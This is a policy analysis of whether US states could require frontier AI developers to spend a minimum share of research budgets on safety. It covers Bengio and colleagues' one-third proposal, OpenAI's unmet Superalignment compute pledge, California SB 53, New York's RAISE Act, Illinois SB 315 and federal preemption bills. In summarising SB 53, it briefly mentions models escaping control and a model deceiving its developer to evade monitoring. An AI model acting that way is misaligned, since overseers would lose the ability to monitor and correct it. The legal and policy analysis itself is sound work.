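# Could US States Require AI Developers to Spend a Minimum Share on Safety Research?

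## What is a safety research floor, and why might a state impose one?

A safety research floor is a legal requirement that AI developers devote at least a set share of their research money, computing power or staff to making AI safe. Safety research includes testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, tracing how a model arrives at its answers, and finding training methods that keep a model under human control. Capability research, by contrast, makes models more powerful. No US state is known to have enacted a research floor, so any account of its legality has to predict how courts would apply existing law to a hypothetical statute.

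States have begun to regulate frontier developers, the companies that train models above a statutory threshold of computing power ("compute"), usually 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, several recent state laws require companies to describe their safety practices publicly. Developers usually do this in a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A legislature can go further and require developers to test their models before release or admit outside auditors. A research floor would instead set a minimum share of a developer's research budget that must go to safety. A developer with a tiny safety team could publish an accurate framework, run every test on its list and admit auditors but still fall short of the floor, and meeting the floor would not require a developer to publish anything.

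### Money, compute or staff

The choice of unit matters because the same work can measure high in one of the three units and low in another. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of training data. Machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while human-written data is expensive and takes none. A developer facing a floor in one unit could choose whichever kind of safety project met it with the least inconvenience. Casper and colleagues were writing about the thresholds that decide which models a law covers, and they recommended separate triggers for cost and compute to make gaming harder, but the same reasoning applies to a floor.

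Compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list questions a statute would have to settle, such as whether to include the compute used to generate synthetic data, and whether to count a training run twice when it fails and restarts from a checkpoint. They add that states may answer differently, so a model could be covered in one state but not in another. They suggest regulating companies rather than models, with a trigger such as yearly spending on AI research and development.

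Staff numbers cover a shrinking part of the work because they leave out AI agents, though they look like the simplest measure. Soni's September 2026 Reuters article, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the main internal platform of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

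Money is the most workable of the three for a state, since companies already keep financial accounts and auditors know how to read them. The example floor, a hypothetical statute used as the test case from here on, is therefore based on spending. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million a year, and it requires them to put at least 10% of their yearly AI research spending into safety research.

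A hypothetical developer spends $10 billion a year on AI research, including $300 million, or 3%, on safety. A 10% floor would require it to spend $1 billion on safety, $700 million more than it does now. If its total stayed at $10 billion, capability research would fall from $9.7 billion to $9 billion, a cut of about 7%. To avoid that cut, the developer would need about $778 million in new money, because the extra safety spending also raises the total to which the 10% applies.

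### Where the idea comes from

The best-known call for a fixed share came from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. They urged major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, a sum they described as comparable to funding for capabilities. The work they counted ranges from interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings) and tests for dangerous capabilities to reducing bias and defending society against misuse. They did not derive the one-third from a model of risk, and they presented it as an appeal to whoever controls the budgets, not as a proposed law. The duties they wanted regulators to impose were separate and included incident reporting, registration and access for auditors.

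OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made a promise of this kind in July 2023. It set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and pledged that 20% of the computing power it had secured so far would go to this problem over four years. Less than a year later it disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote publicly on leaving that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, a later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's actual share at about 1% to 2%, on the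 company's oldest hardware.

According to Kahn's account, nobody had settled what the 20% meant. One of his sources said that the team never learned whether to expect 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with the bulk in the fourth year. OpenAI has since denied that it promised the compute to that team specifically, which leaves open what other work would have counted. The pledge also covered only compute secured by July 2023, so its share of the company's total would have shrunk as OpenAI bought more chips. A statute can specify the base, the period and what work qualifies, and it can attach a penalty, which the pledge lacked.

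The published proposal closest to a legal floor is the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026. It recommends that the US government require frontier companies to use a minimum fraction of their compute for safety research whose results they publish, or donate that compute to outside safety nonprofits. The minimum would start at about 5% and rise to about 25% if the scheme seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress. These are fractions of all compute, including the compute that serves customers, so they are stricter than the same percentages of research compute would be. In the project's fuller version, 70% of compute goes to outside customers, 25% to safety and 5% to capability research, so safety would take five-sixths of the compute left for research. IFP, a Washington think tank, has suggested a looser variant in which policy would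 give companies incentives to shift resources toward safety research, or toward spreading existing AI more widely, if automated AI research crosses a defined risk threshold.

### How much developers spend now

There is little evidence on the share AI developers actually devote to safety research. The best figure comes from Anthropic's own *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes compute allocation as one of three metrics. Soni reported that in one sample week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself.

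Anthropic called the figures conservative because, when compute advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that compute as capability work. It also cautioned, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment, since some safety research relies more on human expertise. That suggests safety's share of the company's spending could be higher than 6%, though nobody outside the company can check. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), an economist's model of how a developer should divide its chips, points out that the estimate rests on best-effort labels. It also quotes Anthropic's registration statement for investors, in which the company says it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". So Anthropic, which has published more on this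 question than any other developer, does not yet keep the accounts that a floor would require.

The other available figures measure different things. The 1% to 2% figure for OpenAI covers one team rather than all of the company's safety work, and the estimate by Bengio and colleagues that 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety includes papers from universities as well as companies. These figures don't establish an industry average, but they make it plausible that a 10% floor would force at least some large developers to change their budgets. The 3% starting point in the example floor is also plausible.

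### The case for a floor, and the main objection

Economists would describe safety research as a positive externality, meaning that its benefits go largely to people who do not pay for it. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* argues that research on security and responsible development serves the public but does not necessarily bring AI developers any direct financial return, and that developers may believe it delays their products. If a project costs $100 million, saves the developer $60 million in future trouble and spares everyone else $200 million in expected harm, society gains from it, but the developer would lose $40 million and turn it down. Competition makes the problem worse, since a company that funds such work alone gives its rivals a lead. A spending floor that applies to every large developer removes that disadvantage among them. Haykel instead proposes a tax credit, which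 pays for the research rather than requiring it.

In Gan's model, doubling safety compute from 5% to 10% of the total speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth, because half of that learning needs no dedicated compute and the rest has diminishing returns. Even so, raising safety's share from 5% to just under 15% by taking compute from customers, with capability research untouched, lowers the modelled probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%. Gan states that these numbers follow from assumed risk judgments, most of them taken from an example by the AI Futures Project, and are not estimates. A floor could matter a great deal if those assumptions hold, but no one has been able to test them.

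Gan also asks whether the compute should come from customers or from capability research. In his baseline, taking it from capability research loses less once that research uses more than about 64% of a developer's compute. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share may be lower. Still, it gives some support to a floor that, like the example floor, draws on the research budget.

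The main objection is that the share of resources devoted to safety research does not measure safety. One developer can spend $1 billion on safety research badly while another makes a decisive discovery with a small team. The law would also have to define what counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and regulators to struggle to tell the two apart because companies know so much more than they do. Casper and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", or presenting capability work as safety work.

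A floor would make this worse. At present a developer has no legal reason to inflate its safety share, and Anthropic could count the doubtful cases as capability research without penalty. Under a 10% floor, a developer would have a financial reason to count every doubtful case as safety, and it might climb from 6% to 10% by relabelling, without changing what its researchers do. Even an honest developer would tend to fill its quota with the safety projects that help its products most, which it already had the best reason to fund.

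Defenders of a floor have two replies. The first is that regulators can at least count inputs, whereas no one can yet measure the safety of a frontier model with confidence. Bengio and colleagues note that current tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. The second is that a floor can be designed to address the labelling problem. Casper and colleagues would have developers justify each claim that an activity only reduces risk, in an itemised report open to audit. The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the results and most of the code, so that a developer that used its safety quota for capability research would be funding work for its competitors. It concedes that this could push companies toward less useful safety work, since they would keep their production code out of research they had to publish. It also considers compute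 shares an imperfect proxy and would like the law eventually to limit risk itself.

A state could still defend a floor despite this objection. But because a floor only requires effort, the state would have to argue that more effort makes harm less likely.

### Why the question falls to the states

States have a general authority, called the police power, to legislate for the health, safety and welfare of their residents. Congress may act only under the powers that the Constitution lists, such as the power to regulate commerce among the states. A state legislature would therefore not need a clause in the federal Constitution permitting the example floor, and opponents would have to show that the Constitution forbids it or that a federal law displaces it.

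Congress has so far left room for states to act. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a mid-2026 paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group where Haykel works, reports that California, New York and Illinois had passed frontier AI laws while the number of federal proposals was still growing. It adds that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, is an agreement rather than a statute, and Gan notes that it sets aside no compute for safety research.

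That could change. If Congress legislates, the question becomes preemption, the displacement of state law by valid federal law. Preemption is express when the federal statute explicitly identifies the state laws it overrides. A clause barring states from regulating how frontier developers conduct research would expressly preempt the example floor.

Preemption can also be implied, which leaves more for courts to decide. Courts will set aside a state law that conflicts with a federal one, either because a company cannot obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. For instance, if Congress had deliberately left research budgets to developers, a developer could comply with the example floor without breaking federal law and still argue that the floor obstructs Congress's plan. Courts will also set aside a state law, even without a conflict, where federal regulation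 is thorough enough to occupy the whole field. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to rule out implied and field preemption for most AI law, and to preempt state law only if the federal framework is strong.

A state's power to set a research floor depends heavily on whether Congress sets a federal minimum or a federal ceiling. If a federal statute required a safety share of 5% as a minimum, a state could still require 10%, but if the 5% were a ceiling, the state could not require more and the example floor would be preempted. Sponsors of federal minimums call their approach "floor preemption", a term for how a federal law treats stricter state laws on any subject, which is unrelated to a research floor.

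Even if Congress never acts, a state floor would have to satisfy the dormant Commerce Clause, which bars states from discriminating against interstate commerce or unduly burdening it. Courts have inferred this rule from Congress's power over that commerce.

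## What do state frontier-AI laws require now, and could they carry a floor?

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law for frontier AI developers, but none sets a minimum for spending on safety research. The laws require developers to publish their safety practices, follow them and report serious incidents. No state agency appears to have the power to add a 10% floor by regulation, so a state that wanted one would have to pass a statute. California could add one with a fairly short amendment, because its law already covers the same companies as the example floor.

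### SB 1047 and the turn to transparency

California's legislature first tried a more demanding approach, passing Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill placed duties on developers, companies that supply computing power and auditors, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). One of the bill's most controversial provisions concerned a "kill switch", a way to shut down a model and all its copies if they passed certain risk thresholds.

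The industry strongly opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. But the law he signed a year later also covers only very large models, so the burden of the bill's duties probably influenced the veto more than its threshold did.

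After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend a policy, and Wiener announced a new effort to "boost transparency", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The result was SB 53, which an analysis for the California State Assembly described as much narrower than SB 1047, "very light-touch", and as relying on transparency to make developers safe and accountable.

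CSIS concludes that the most burdensome state proposals have failed, while modest ones that mirror existing company practice have become law. That pattern counts against a research floor. The best available figure, from Anthropic, is that about 6% of research compute goes to safety, so a 10% floor would probably require more than current practice.

Still, a requirement that legislators reject one year can pass the next. California legislators added mandatory outside evaluations to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed them before final passage, and New York legislators dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. In 2026, Illinois made outside audits mandatory.

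### What the laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers a developer once it starts training a model above the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those with gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates.

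A large developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, and review it at least once a year. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, and prevents theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). It must also cover models that the developer uses only internally.

The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as the risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

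Developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. Large developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Such incidents include a loss of control that causes injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

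New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same thresholds and framework topics as SB 53, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe so.

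The RAISE Act also creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The act otherwise closely follows the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin in 2028 (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party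 Oversight*).

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, printed before final passage, requires a large developer to hire an auditor each year and give the auditor access to unredacted documents. The developer must have no financial interest in the auditor. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and transparency duties, and the developer publishes a redacted copy of the report. This version also delays the duty to publish a framework until January 1, 2028. Some details may have changed before the governor signed the bill.

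California added two laws about auditors on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme voluntary, and the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to hire one or undergo an audit. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an AI audit covered by the law must be on the register, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

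| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Incident deadline | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a framework; publish model reports; report incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
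| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As SB 53, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Attorney General; new office for disclosure statements | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (engrossed bill for duties, deadline and penalties) | Same thresholds | As New York, plus a yearly independent audit | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Attorney General; emergency management agency for disclosure statements | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
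| California SB 813 | Auditors that want state designation | Meet the state's criteria; report yearly | None | Government Operations Agency | Loss of designation | January 1, 2027; criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells or conducts covered AI audits | Register; stay independent of the client | None | Government Operations Agency, which can refer cases to the Attorney General | Removal from the register, apart from any penalty after referral | Registration compulsory from January 1, 2029 |

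### Could an agency add a floor?

None of these laws sets a minimum for the resources a developer must give to safety, though a few have related provisions. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, but not for research. SB 53 provides for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster to support safe and ethical AI, but only if the legislature funds it. Illinois's engrossed bill has auditors examine whether a developer has "empowered" the senior staff responsible for its internal controls. An auditor might reasonably mention an underfunded safety team in that review, but the bill sets no minimum budget for the team.

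Bills still before state legislatures seem to follow the same model. CSIS compared six state bills, including pending ones in Michigan and Massachusetts, with international and company frameworks. It found four obligations common to all of them: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing those risks. Spending a minimum share on safety research is not among the four. But states have introduced hundreds of AI bills in the past few years, so an obscure one could contain such a proposal.

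An agency can make only the rules its statute authorises, and SB 53 gives California's agencies little rulemaking power. Under AGORA's text of the law, the Office of Emergency Services may adopt regulations that recognise federal incident-reporting rules as a substitute for state ones. The Department of Technology must consider each year whether the law's definitions still fit frontier AI, but it can only send recommendations to the legislature. Neither power covers research budgets.

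Under the State Senate's text, New York's new office has a broader power to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". A floor would not implement any of those provisions, because none concerns research spending. The office may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides that they would help safety and transparency. It could plausibly use this power to make large developers report their safety share, but a duty to spend money is not a reporting requirement.

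It could also try to collect the figure through the disclosure statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office". Illinois's engrossed bill has the same wording for its own agency but lacks a general rulemaking clause like New York's. A developer could object that research spending is unlike the items both texts list for the statement, which are mainly owners, addresses and contacts. New York's separate power over reporting is therefore a safer basis for requiring the figure.

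California's audit laws would not help an agency impose a floor either. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to write minimum compliance standards and "advanced safety standards", according to another California State Assembly analysis. Even the minimum standards would only have measured whether a system met existing legal requirements. The final law has no commission, and its text on GovBuddy rules out liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard". If one of the law's working groups recommended a 10% safety share, developers could ignore it.

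SB 813 makes an audit under a recognised standard relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. If such a standard came to include a minimum share of spending on safety research, developers might have a small reason to meet it voluntarily, because doing so could strengthen their defence.

SB 53 overrides local rules adopted from 2025 onwards on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco could not impose its own spending floor for that purpose. Illinois's engrossed bill would reserve the regulation of frontier models to the state, so cities there could not set a floor either.

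### Could a developer's own promise become enforceable?

A safety share could become enforceable indirectly if a developer committed to one in its own framework. SB 53 allows a penalty when a large developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and New York's law and Illinois's engrossed bill contain the same rule. If the hypothetical developer that spends 3% of its research budget on safety stated in its framework that it would spend at least 10% of its yearly AI research budget on safety research, but continued to spend 3%, the Attorney General would have a good argument that it had broken the law.

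The argument depends on whether a budget promise is part of a framework. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A rule for funding research into those risks fits this definition reasonably well. The developer could reply that a budget target is not a protocol, and that none of the ten required topics concerns spending. But the penalty applies to the developer's "own" framework and is not limited to the required topics, so the Attorney General's reading is probably better.

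Breaking a public pledge like OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its compute would trigger this penalty today only if the pledge also appeared in the company's framework. SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban would therefore cover a company that falsely claimed to have delivered the 20%, but probably not one that sincerely promised it and later changed its mind.

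Even a spending promise written into a developer's framework could be too vague to enforce. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so a sentence such as "we aim to increase our investment in safety" would be acceptable and almost impossible to breach. An enforceable promise would need to state a percentage and a time period, and define "research spending" and "safety research".

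A bigger problem is that the developer can withdraw the promise. SB 53 lets it change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The developer doesn't need approval, and the law sets no test for a good justification. A developer that realised in November that it would miss its 10% target could delete the target and argue in January that it had never broken it. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety commitments in the past two years.

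This route also gives developers a reason not to promise a specific share. A company that promised 10% and spent 8% could face a penalty, while a rival that spent 1% without making a promise would not. The penalty of $1 million per violation is also small compared with the $700 million a year that the hypothetical developer would save by staying at 3%.

Illinois has the best means of detecting whether a developer has broken a promise to spend a certain share on safety research. The yearly auditor would have to check whether the developer was following its framework, and could compare a share promised there with the company's books. California's Attorney General receives no regular accounts of research spending and might depend on a whistleblower. The Illinois audit would make a promise more credible for as long as the developer kept it in the framework, but would not require any developer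 to make one.

### Is transparency enough?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says no existing law requires adequate safety practices, and it wants one that does. Its blueprint for federal legislation, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, calls the state laws necessary steps but notes that a developer can comply with them by publishing an inadequate framework.

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before it releases a model, but lets the developer decide what is adequate. The legislature's findings mention "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but these state a purpose and do not create a duty. Illinois's engrossed bill has auditors check whether a developer follows its framework and has sound internal controls, but not whether the framework would keep people safe.

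This criticism only partly supports a research floor. ARI wants a federal regulator to set minimum standards based on what models can do and how developers operate. A developer that spends 10% of its research budget on safety could fail such a standard while one that spends 4% passes, so someone who accepts ARI's criticism could still prefer safety standards to spending rules.

The opposing view is that the law should require only transparency for now. California's legislature argued in SB 53's findings that a transparent body of evidence lets policymakers protect consumers while drawing on the industry's expertise. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the law in his signing statement as a model of "well-balanced AI policies". Companies prefer flexible rules, according to CSIS, because they want to make decisions that suit their own products and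 business models. A fixed percentage would reduce that freedom before legislators knew how much developers were spending or what more money would achieve.

That is a good reason to be cautious about choosing 10%, but a weaker defence of the present laws, which don't require developers to disclose their safety share either. A legislature that believed in transparency could start by requiring that disclosure, which would also show whether a floor was necessary and where to set it.

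### How could California add the example floor to SB 53?

California would not need to write a new law from scratch. A hypothetical amendment to SB 53 could add five provisions:

1. "AI research spending" means everything that a large frontier developer and its affiliates spend in a calendar year on researching, developing and training AI models, including computing power, salaries and data. It excludes the cost of serving customers.
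2. "Safety research" means research whose main purpose is to assess, reduce or control catastrophic risk. It excludes work whose main purpose is to improve a model's performance, and the cost of preparing reports under this chapter.
3. In each calendar year, a large frontier developer shall devote at least 10% of its AI research spending to safety research.
4. By April 30 of the following year, the developer shall send the Attorney General an itemised account of its AI research spending and its safety research, with a certificate from an independent auditor.
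5. A large frontier developer that fails to meet the minimum or to send a compliant account is liable for a civil penalty.

The amendment would not need to define who is covered, since SB 53's thresholds for a large frontier developer match those of the example floor. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company that had already started training a frontier model would know on January 1 whether the floor applied to it. The spending definition would need to include affiliates, or a developer could raise its safety share by moving capability research into a sister company.

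Defining safety research would be the hardest part. Using SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would keep the floor consistent with the rest of the law, but it would exclude much of the work on bias and everyday harms that Bengio and colleagues included in their one-third. It also wouldn't settle how to count mixed projects. The legislature would probably have to give an agency the power to issue and update detailed rules. The Office of Emergency Services lacks that power now and has no obvious expertise in research accounts.

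The penalty provision is essential because SB 53 allows penalties only for listed breaches: failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a banned statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow one's own framework. If the legislature added a spending duty without extending the list, the Attorney General could penalise a developer for not sending its account but not for spending too little. The amendment would also need to set a penalty amount, and the current cap of $1 million is very small compared with the sums at stake.

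California's new audit laws could supply some of the auditors. GovBuddy's text of SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks controls "implemented for an AI system or model" to comply with state law. A company-wide research budget might fall outside that definition, so the amendment should state who may certify the account. Accountants are an obvious choice. According to CalMatters' digest, AB 1405 already exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of its rules for registered auditors.

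SB 53 has a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part. An amending bill should include its own, so that a successful challenge to the floor would leave the reporting duties intact. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, or "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". A floor within SB 53 would have the same limits, so it could survive only as long as Congress did not preempt it.

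## Has Congress barred state floors, and would its pending bills do so?

Congress has not barred state research floors. By early December 2026 it had passed no general statute displacing state AI laws, although some members had been trying to since the spring of 2025. Only an enacted law can preempt state law, so none of the failed or pending bills would stop California from amending SB 53 today. But a state considering a floor has to think about which of these bills might become law later, because their effects on the example floor would differ greatly. The broadest bill would have displaced the entire floor. The FRONTIER Act, the most developed bill now pending, would probably leave the duty to spend 10% in place but remove the accounts and audits that the state would use to enforce it.

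### The moratorium and the defence bill

The House passed the first of these proposals in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It exempted laws that removed legal obstacles to AI, laws that treated AI the same as comparable technology, and criminal penalties.

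The example floor fits none of those exceptions, because it singles out AI developers and costs them money. A court would probably have rejected a state's argument that a spending rule regulates a company's budget rather than its models, since the rule applies only to companies that train frontier models and is meant to change how they develop those models.

The Senate could pass a budget bill by a simple majority only if its provisions concerned the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband funding would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. California could have kept a floor by giving up the money. Opponents feared the wording also put at risk the $42 billion Congress had already set aside for broadband, which would have made refusal far more expensive.

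In the last days before the vote, Cruz reached a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state protects musicians against AI imitations. They agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on the use of people's names and likenesses, as long as those laws did not unduly burden AI. The exemptions would not have covered research spending. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, and on July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

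The moratorium's opponents included state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. They wanted to protect different laws, and the moratorium threatened all of them without replacing them with federal rules. A senator who cared only about child safety had as much reason to vote against it as one who wanted strict rules for frontier developers. The vote is therefore weak evidence that Congress would tolerate a research floor. A narrower preemption clause, covering only laws on frontier developers, would give most of these opponents less reason to object.

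House Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 with the annual defence authorisation bill, to which lawmakers often attach unrelated measures because Congress passes it every year. That attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 in December.

### The drafts of spring 2026

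In March 2026, Blackburn released a draft of her own comprehensive AI bill, which has separate sections on preemption and severability (Office of Sen. Blackburn). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that litigates for free enterprise, says she openly calls for "one national standard" and contrasts her approach with later House proposals that compromised on the scope and duration of preemption.

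In June, as the White House and members of Congress renewed their effort to override state AI laws, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted Blackburn's spokesperson as saying that her package was not "blanket pre-emption" of all laws on AI or child safety. Her office emphasised protections for children, creators and communities, so a bill could spare the state laws that matter most to her supporters and still displace rules on frontier research, including a research floor. The example floor's survival would depend on whether the national standard covered how developers manage catastrophic risk, because the floor defines safety research by reference to that risk.

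The Washington Legal Foundation also argues that a bill can displace state AI laws without expressly setting a national standard. It cites a proposal by Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell under which federal agencies would help develop voluntary best practices. The foundation expects this to let the agencies occupy the whole field of AI regulation, which would impliedly preempt state law. Preemption of a research floor seems doubtful, because best practices that developers may ignore leave states plenty of room to set one.

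The next proposal was bipartisan. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill preempting state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. On June 4 they released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. For three years, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. States would have kept their generally applicable laws and their authority over what happens after deployment.

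This wording would almost certainly have covered the example floor, which applies only to AI developers and governs work they do mostly before deployment. A state might reply that some safety research has no connection to any particular model. But the floor also affects the rest of the research budget, because a developer would have to cut capability work or find more money to meet it.

The draft's treatment of another California law supports this reading. Trahan's office said the clause would displace AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A developer can write such a summary without changing how it trains a model. If requiring a summary counts as regulating development, requiring a developer to move $700 million a year from one kind of research to another surely does too.

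DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the clause could also preempt the three main frontier laws, which Trahan's office described as "federalized". California therefore could not have protected a floor by placing it in SB 53.

The three-year limit would have made this a delay rather than a permanent ban. If the draft had become law on January 1, 2027, a state could have begun enforcing a floor in January 2030, unless Congress renewed the clause. That is a long delay in this industry, because the example floor's 10% is based on developers' 2026 spending, and by 2030 AI systems may be doing most of the research.

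Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, defended it as an alternative to "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, opposed any preemption of state authority over AI development. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called restricting the states' power to act "a generational mistake".

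In a June 16 letter, a group of 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize" the freeze in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). For example, even if a state were confident that its research floor did not regulate "development", a developer could sue, and the state might spend much of the three years defending the case.

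### What the FRONTIER Act would bar

Obernolte and Trahan then split their draft into 11 bills. The provisions on frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on July 23. The House referred it the same day to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its science committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a federal version of the duties in the state laws. Every developer above 10^26 operations would have to publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish and follow a frontier AI framework and undergo a yearly audit.

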